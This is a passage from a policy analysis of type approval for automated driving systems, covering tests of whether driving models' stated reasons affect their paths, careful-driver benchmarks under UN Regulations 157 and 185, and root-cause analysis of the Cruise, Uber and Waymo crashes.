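Many end-to-end systems also display detected objects, but the display helps explain the planned path only to the extent that those detections affect it. VAD, for example, planned nearly the same paths even when Li and colleagues blanked its images. An assessor should therefore ask for a diagram showing every route by which information reaches the planner. For driving models that write reasons, the diagram alone can show whether those reasons could affect the path. Manalu and colleagues left out one model, OmniDrive, because the part that plans its path never receives the text, so the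 written reasons cannot produce the path.

A modular design is easier to examine but not necessarily safer. A manufacturer might reasonably choose an end-to-end system because it drives better, and supply more evidence from paired tests to make up for what an assessor cannot inspect.

### Access, skill and confidentiality

EU law already lets a technical service inspect software and algorithms. To use the methods described here, the service would have to run the software and, for most of them, change something while it runs.

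| Access | What the assessor can do |
|---|---|
| Run the system on chosen scenes | Compare reasons with paths, and remove the objects that the reasons cite |
| Replace the text and fix the random choices | Test whether the reason affects the path |
| Read the internal activity | Produce heat maps and train probes |
| Change the internal activity | Test whether the network uses what a probe has found |
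| Use the manufacturer's recordings | Test the system in the conditions for which it was trained |

Outside researchers could do much of this with Alpamayo only because NVIDIA had published the trained weights. Even so, licensing restrictions forced Nguyen and colleagues to test it in an unfamiliar simulator, and they urged developers to repeat the tests with suitable data. A technical service could insist on that data. If a supplier built the driving system, the manufacturer may not hold the weights, so its contract with the supplier would have to provide for this access.

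The service would need an engineer who can modify a running network, someone who can design a controlled experiment, and a driving expert to judge what the car should have done. The work is laborious. For their object-removal tests, Manalu and colleagues prepared more than 3,000 outlines of objects in individual camera frames, which people had to check and correct.

The manufacturer would want to protect its weights and recordings, so the service could work on a computer at the manufacturer's premises and take away only the results. In return, the service would need to keep its test scenes secret, verify that the software is the version that will go on sale, and be free to report every result to the authority. The agreement should also let the authority share the evidence behind its decision with the other countries that accept the approval.

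These arrangements would have to continue after approval, because a probe or feature from the old version may mean something different after retraining.

### Whether these methods could justify a refusal

Neither a heat map nor a probe is reliable enough to justify refusing approval. A manufacturer could counter a worrying heat map with one made by another method, and a probe might fail because of its own flaws rather than the network's. Ullrich and colleagues don't expect formal proofs of safety for such complex AI systems at this stage, so an authority can't reasonably demand a complete account of the network either.

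Internal interventions are stronger evidence, but researchers have mostly tried them on forecasting networks and simple planners. No agreed standard specifies how large an effect should concern an assessor. If switching off an internal feature that represents shadows stops a car from braking for pedestrians, the assessor should design road scenes in which pedestrians cast no shadow. If the car then fails to brake, the authority can refuse approval because of that failure, and the internal evidence helps show that it was not due to chance.

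Changing a system's stated reasons is mature enough for the narrower purpose of testing a manufacturer's claims about them. Suppose a safety case relies on the system's reasons to show that it brakes for pedestrians. If reversing those reasons does not change the car's path, the authority can reject that part of the argument, and refuse approval if the remaining evidence is too weak. Failing the test would not show that the car is unsafe, since a car can drive well while giving false reasons. It would also not count against a manufacturer that makes no claims about the reasons.

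Editing the object list of a modular system is an ordinary software test. If the planner fails to brake for a pedestrian who is correctly listed and in the car's path, an authority can refuse approval without new scientific research.

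## Deciding what caused a crash and whether it was preventable

After a collision, an authority has to find out why the car drove as it did and judge whether better driving would have prevented the collision. It has only the one scene that occurred, whereas an assessor testing a driving system before approval can choose the scenes. Whether the collision was preventable is a counterfactual question, and it has been part of the UN approval rules since they first covered automated driving in 2021.

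### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads until they ask the driver to take over. An active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is foreseeable if a manufacturer could expect the kind of situation that led to it, such as another car moving into the lane. Whether it is preventable depends on what a competent and careful driver could have done.

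To decide whether an automated car's driving caused a collision, an investigator has to imagine the competent and careful driver in its place and ask whether the cars would still have collided. Without this comparison, saying that the car caused the collision would tell us little. In one sense, the car's presence caused all its collisions, because none of them would have happened if it had stayed in its garage.

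An annex describes two simulated drivers as guidance for three situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower vehicle, or a car ahead brakes. Both can brake but not steer. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) explains how the simulated drivers work.

Performance model 1 does not react to a car in the next lane while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its lane. Once the car leaves this zone, the model allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and another 0.75 seconds before braking can start. It brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds. Its deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared (0.774 g) and stays there.

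### A car cuts in

Suppose a slower car cuts in and the gap closes at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second). The model driver uses up the gap as follows.

| Phase | Duration | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 4.4 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 8.3 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 6.2 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.2 s | 5.1 m |

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 24 metres at the moment the other car leaves its 0.375-metre zone. If the gap was 30 metres, the collision was preventable, and an automated car that hit the other vehicle fails the comparison. At 20 metres, the model driver would have collided too.

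The model driver would also have crashed, but at a closing speed of only about 28 km/h. An automated car that never noticed the other vehicle would hit it at the full 40 km/h, with about twice the energy. Both collisions count as unpreventable, although the second involves a serious defect. The regulation separately requires the system to minimise risks when it detects a possible collision, so an assessor should also compare impact speeds.

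Whether a crash is judged preventable also depends on the chosen reaction times. With a delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.75, the model would need almost three metres less distance. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for its values, although the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background.

### How the verdicts differ

The main text of the regulation has its own rule for cut-ins. It applies when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking, provided that the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must then avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

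v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At 40 km/h, the limit is about 1.28 seconds, or 14.2 metres.

The rule and performance model 1 can give different results for the same event. Suppose the other car is 1.8 metres wide and moves sideways at 1 metre per second from the centre of a lane 3.5 metres wide. The car then takes about 0.8 seconds, ignoring the width of the painted line, to get from the edge of its zone to the point where the rule applies. By then, the model driver's 24 metres have shrunk to 15.5. If the gap at that point is 15 metres, the rule requires the automated car to avoid a collision that the model driver would have had at about 10 km/h.

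If the other car drifts at half that speed, the disagreement is reversed. The model driver has more warning and still needs a starting gap of 24 metres, but the cut-in rule requires the automated car to avoid the collision only if the starting gap was more than about 31 metres. With a gap of 28 metres, the model driver would avoid a collision that the cut-in rule does not require the automated car to avoid, although the general ban on preventable collisions would still apply.

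Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, anticipates more than model 1. It rates how threatening the situation is from 0 to 1 and brakes in proportion, at up to 4 metres per second squared before a collision is imminent and up to 6 once it is. In this example, its emergency braking takes about 1.5 metres more than model 1's because its maximum braking is weaker. Starting to brake about 0.14 seconds earlier makes up for the difference.

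*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares four ways of deciding which motorway collisions are preventable. The four are the two simulated drivers, the rule for cut-ins, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances that is not part of the regulation. An important difference between them is whether the driver eases off early or waits and then brakes fully.

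Olleja and colleagues tested the two simulated drivers on 38 real cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash. They reconstructed how both vehicles moved, removed the human driver's braking, and let each simulated driver take over while the other car followed its original path. This is a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, since only one driver's response changes.

Model 1 generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three of the 38 events. Model 2 generally braked much earlier, possibly because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements. An authority relying on model 1 could therefore excuse an automated car for a crash that an ordinary driver had avoided, while one relying on model 2 might expect more than most careful drivers can manage.

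The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the 38 events included none in which the human driver crashed. The sample also left out drivers who were distracted or steered away. The comparison still gives good reason to doubt that model 1 represents a competent and careful driver in sudden cut-ins. Olleja and colleagues conclude that both models need substantial improvement if they are to remain in regulations.

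The Joint Research Centre had raised similar doubts before the regulation took effect. In a 2020 presentation on the Japanese method behind model 1, Ciuffo praised the method as transparent and simple but criticised its lack of validation and its narrow idea of an attentive driver. He also objected that it did not account for what modern technology could add to safety. If a radar can detect a cut-in sooner than a person can, a manufacturer can still meet a human benchmark without using that advantage.

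The models are also hard to apply to other situations. *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles* notes that they do not work for merging onto a motorway, and proposes a separate careful-driver model for merging, built partly with reinforcement learning. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) used the Fuzzy Safety Model to plan and analyse cut-in tests beyond the regulation's scope. City traffic would need many more models to cover encounters with cyclists, children and double-parked vans.

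### The careful driver in Regulation No. 185

UN Regulation No. 185 will cover all these situations, and its drafters did not choose a driver model. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (May 2026) proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard, taking national differences into account. Manufacturers could use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or some other method.

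A manufacturer that uses a reference driver simulates a careful person in the same situation and compares the outcomes, as in the cut-in example. With a behaviour-based approach, it would presumably define careful driving and check that its system drives that way. For instance, it might check that the system passes a parked van slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out. This can reveal bad driving that did not lead to a crash.

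In July, the experts agreed on a text that describes the careful driver as a general, technology-neutral comparator and does not presume that any method is better than another (GlobalAutoRegs). It allows manufacturers to combine methods and says that data about human drivers must be selected and interpreted appropriately. This flexibility suits a regulation that covers vehicles from shuttles to lorries. But two manufacturers could reach opposite conclusions about identical crashes, and an authority will have to decide which explanation to accept.

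The Scottish Law Commission lists three options for how safe an automated car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some consultation respondents thought all three were too low. If an automated car has right of way and hits someone who ignores a red light, a fault-based standard would tend to excuse it, but the careful-driver standard would not if a careful driver would have stopped.

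### What counts as causing a collision

Paragraph 6.1.2.1 of Regulation No. 185 deals with causation. The matching paragraph in the draft Global Technical Regulation bans causing collisions and lacks the words "foreseeable and preventable". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the ban and noted that it remains absolute despite a footnote on how complex it is to analyse causation.

SAE asked for a clarification in December 2025, and the drafting group received another proposal to amend the provision in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In May, SAE proposed more detailed wording. If an ADS was involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to carry out a root-cause analysis and explain the result. If the ADS had helped cause the collision, the manufacturer would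 also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the causes (GlobalAutoRegs).

This would have been the most explicit causal requirement in the rules. A manufacturer would have had to identify what went wrong and show that the change addressed it. Reporting that the new software had driven another million kilometres without a collision would not have been enough. SAE wanted to leave collisions after sale to in-service reporting and the law of the country where they happened.

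The proposal does not appear to have entered the binding text. The drafting group's status report of May 2026 lists three accepted proposals, none of them SAE's, and the final corrections to the draft do not mention paragraph 6.1.2.1 (GlobalAutoRegs). UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a summary by the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, does not mention a change to that paragraph either. The World Forum therefore seems to have adopted the ban on causing collisions without a specific duty to analyse those that occur in testing. An authority can still ask for this analysis when it reviews the safety case, since an unexplained collision would weaken any claim that the system is safe.

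### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the light when a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres, reaching roughly 12 km/h.

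Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024. The car's software had located the pedestrian incorrectly and identified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to clear the lane after this kind of impact. A camera on the left had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked them.

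An investigator has to judge the impact and the dragging separately. The other driver's car threw the woman into the lane, leaving very little time to react, so a simulated driver who starts reacting at that moment might well have hit her too. A stricter investigator could start the comparison earlier, when she was still on the crossing, and ask whether a careful driver would already have slowed down.

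The dragging is much easier to judge. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. The Cruise car therefore failed the careful-driver comparison after the collision, even if its driving beforehand was acceptable.

A root-cause analysis should distinguish the trigger, the system's error and the gap in development, because each calls for a different remedy.

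| | In the Cruise crash | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A person was low on the ground in front of the car and then under it | Add sensors that cover this area |
| System's error | The software took a frontal impact for a side impact and chose to pull over | Improve the classification of impacts |
| Gap in development | The car could pull over without confirming that nobody was underneath, and testing had not exposed this | Require confirmation, and look for other manoeuvres that lack it |

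The last row is an inference from the car's behaviour and the recall that followed. It matters most for an approval, because a car with better classification could still drag someone if it misjudged another impact.

### Why a misclassification is not yet a cause

Like a hazard analysis that merely renames the hazard, an explanation that stops at "the network misclassified the impact" only describes the error.

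An earlier crash shows how much such an explanation can leave out. NTSB's *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) draws lessons from the first fatal crash of a test vehicle controlled by a developmental ADS, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber's software detected a woman 5.6 seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software then reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else.

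Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The wrong labels might have done little harm if the software had kept using those positions, a change Uber could have made even if the labels had remained unreliable. The design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also blamed the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, and Uber's inadequate management of safety risks.

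Engineers can test a proposed cause by replaying the recorded event with one factor changed. They first replay it unchanged several times to check that the software makes the same decision it made on the road. For the Cruise crash, they could then make the following changes, one at a time.

| Change in the replay | If the car now stays put | If it still pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Set the type of impact to "frontal" | The wrong classification contributed to the dragging | Another signal can start the manoeuvre |
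| Correct the pedestrian's position just before the impact, and let the software classify the impact | The position error led to the wrong classification | The classifier has a further problem |
| Keep the wrong classification, but require confirmation that nobody is under the car | The missing confirmation also contributed | The software wrongly confirms that the space is clear |

Several of these changes could prevent the dragging, so there may be no single root cause. The manufacturer should choose the remedy that also works in other collisions. Suppose engineers simulate 200 impacts with people in different positions, and the car moves off with someone underneath in 30 of them. If a better classifier reduces that number to 12 and a confirmation rule reduces it to 1, the rule is the better remedy. The engineers also have to count how often the rule needlessly leaves the car standing in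 a dangerous place, since clearing the lane is sometimes safer.

Recorded sensor data are valid in a replay only while the car moves as it did on the road. This is less of a problem for the Cruise crash than for most, because the car had already stopped when its software triggered the pullover. In a cut-in, braking earlier would change everything the sensors recorded afterwards, so engineers need a simulator, which raises the same doubts about realism as in testing before approval.

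An end-to-end system may not have an "impact type" that engineers can edit. They can still change the scene or alter the network's internal activity, but they can be less sure that they have changed only one thing. This supports Japan's concern about root-cause analysis in the UN talks. A manufacturer of such a system should at least store enough data to reproduce the decision exactly.

### A child outside a school

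On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) to under 6 before the impact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

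If Waymo's figures are right, once the child appeared its car responded better than a careful driver could have. But the simulated human in that comparison starts at the same speed as the car. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough before the child appeared, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

If the Waymo car had been driving about one mile per hour slower and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped just short of the child. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so a car that brakes from 17 miles per hour to 6 over a certain distance could stop completely over the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16, miles per hour.

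The trigger was the child running out from behind the SUV. Whether the system also made an error depends on how fast a careful driver would pass double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. A behaviour-based standard could specify that speed, but a model of reaction times cannot. If 17 miles per hour was too fast, the gap in development might be a missing requirement to slow down where children are likely to be hidden, or a failure to recognise the situation.

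Engineers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the child hidden and varying the surroundings. If the car approaches at the same speed on a Sunday when nobody is around as at drop-off time, the school and the children probably don't affect its speed. If it drives more slowly at drop-off time, its speed already depends on the situation, and engineers would need to check whether it slows down enough.

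### Data recorders and reports

Investigators can replay a crash only if the car has stored the necessary data. Regulation No. 157 requires a data storage system to show how the automated system and the human driver interacted, for example who was in control and whether the system had asked the driver to take over. It must hold about 2,500 entries, which the drafters equate with six months of use. Investigators must be able to read the data after a severe impact, even if the car has lost power, and the manufacturer must protect the data against tampering.

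A separate event data recorder stores data such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. If a car has one, investigators must be able to retrieve its data together with the automated system's entries from at least the preceding 30 seconds. The two recorders can show that the system was driving and when it braked, but they would not have shown why the Cruise car pulled over.

For that, an investigator needs the following:

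- the exact software version, settings and map
- the sensor data, or at least the list of detected objects with their positions and labels
- the predicted movements of other road users
- the manoeuvre the system chose, and any messages from remote staff

Camera and lidar data take up a lot of space, so a manufacturer may have to keep only the data from a short period around each unusual event. The definition of "unusual" is therefore important. Hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car, so a recorder triggered only by a sudden change in speed could miss the kind of collision that matters most. The UN group on event data recorders plans to consider trigger sensitivity and whether data survive a crash, with a proposal due in April 2027.

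The ITU (2021), the UN agency for telecommunications, uses a thought experiment called the "Molly problem" to examine what the public would expect from such data. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly, and there are no witnesses. The car's data may then be the only record of whether and when it detected her and how it responded.

Under Regulation No. 185, manufacturers may store the automated system's data in the car or elsewhere, but the data must be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard. This helps outside investigators read the records, though they may still need the manufacturer's software to interpret them.

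In-service reports after a crash also depend on definitions. The Alliance criticised the draft's thresholds as too broad, arguing that "medical attention" could include getting a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a minor bump might damage a sensor and leave an automated car needing a tow. These are reasonable complaints about severity, but minor collisions can still reveal a cause that would be deadly at a higher speed.

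GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* also records a suggestion to stop listing "collision" as an example of failing to meet the requirements, because the ADS does not cause every collision and cannot avoid some of them. This makes sense if manufacturers still have to report collisions. Otherwise, a manufacturer would decide for itself that its system was not to blame before anyone else had seen the evidence.

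SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) suggested that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. Frequency is hard to estimate from a single crash. After one such crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such an estimate depends on knowing what caused the crash, because someone has to decide which other situations count as similar.

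The Cruise case also shows why an authority needs the right to obtain the original records as well as the manufacturer's summary. Cruise had video of the dragging, but its first written reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

### From a finding to a recall or a changed approval

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software responded to collisions. The recall notice described the hazard in general terms, saying that the car might pull over after a collision when it should stay where it is, for instance if a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. A narrower description might have led to a fix that worked only for the original crash.

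A recall does not prove that the manufacturer has found the right cause. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. The company said it had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations. An authority should therefore ask for evidence that the changed software behaves correctly in the original event and in variations of it, and then check that the problem has stopped on the road.

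Under type approval, the authority also has to decide how to treat a software change made in response to a crash. Regulation No. 157 lets it handle the change as a revision, without further tests, if appreciable adverse effects are unlikely. The authority therefore has to consider the effects of even a change that may look small. For example, a rule that keeps the car stationary after every impact could leave it standing in a motorway lane after it hits a piece of debris.

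Regulation No. 157 provides for withdrawing an approval if the cars a manufacturer produces no longer match the approved type. This provision does not cover a case like Cruise's, where every car may match the approved design and the problem is in the design. General EU approval law lets authorities order corrective measures or a recall for vehicles that comply with the rules but still present a serious risk. To use this power against a driving system after a single crash, an authority would need to show that the design caused the crash and is likely to endanger someone again.
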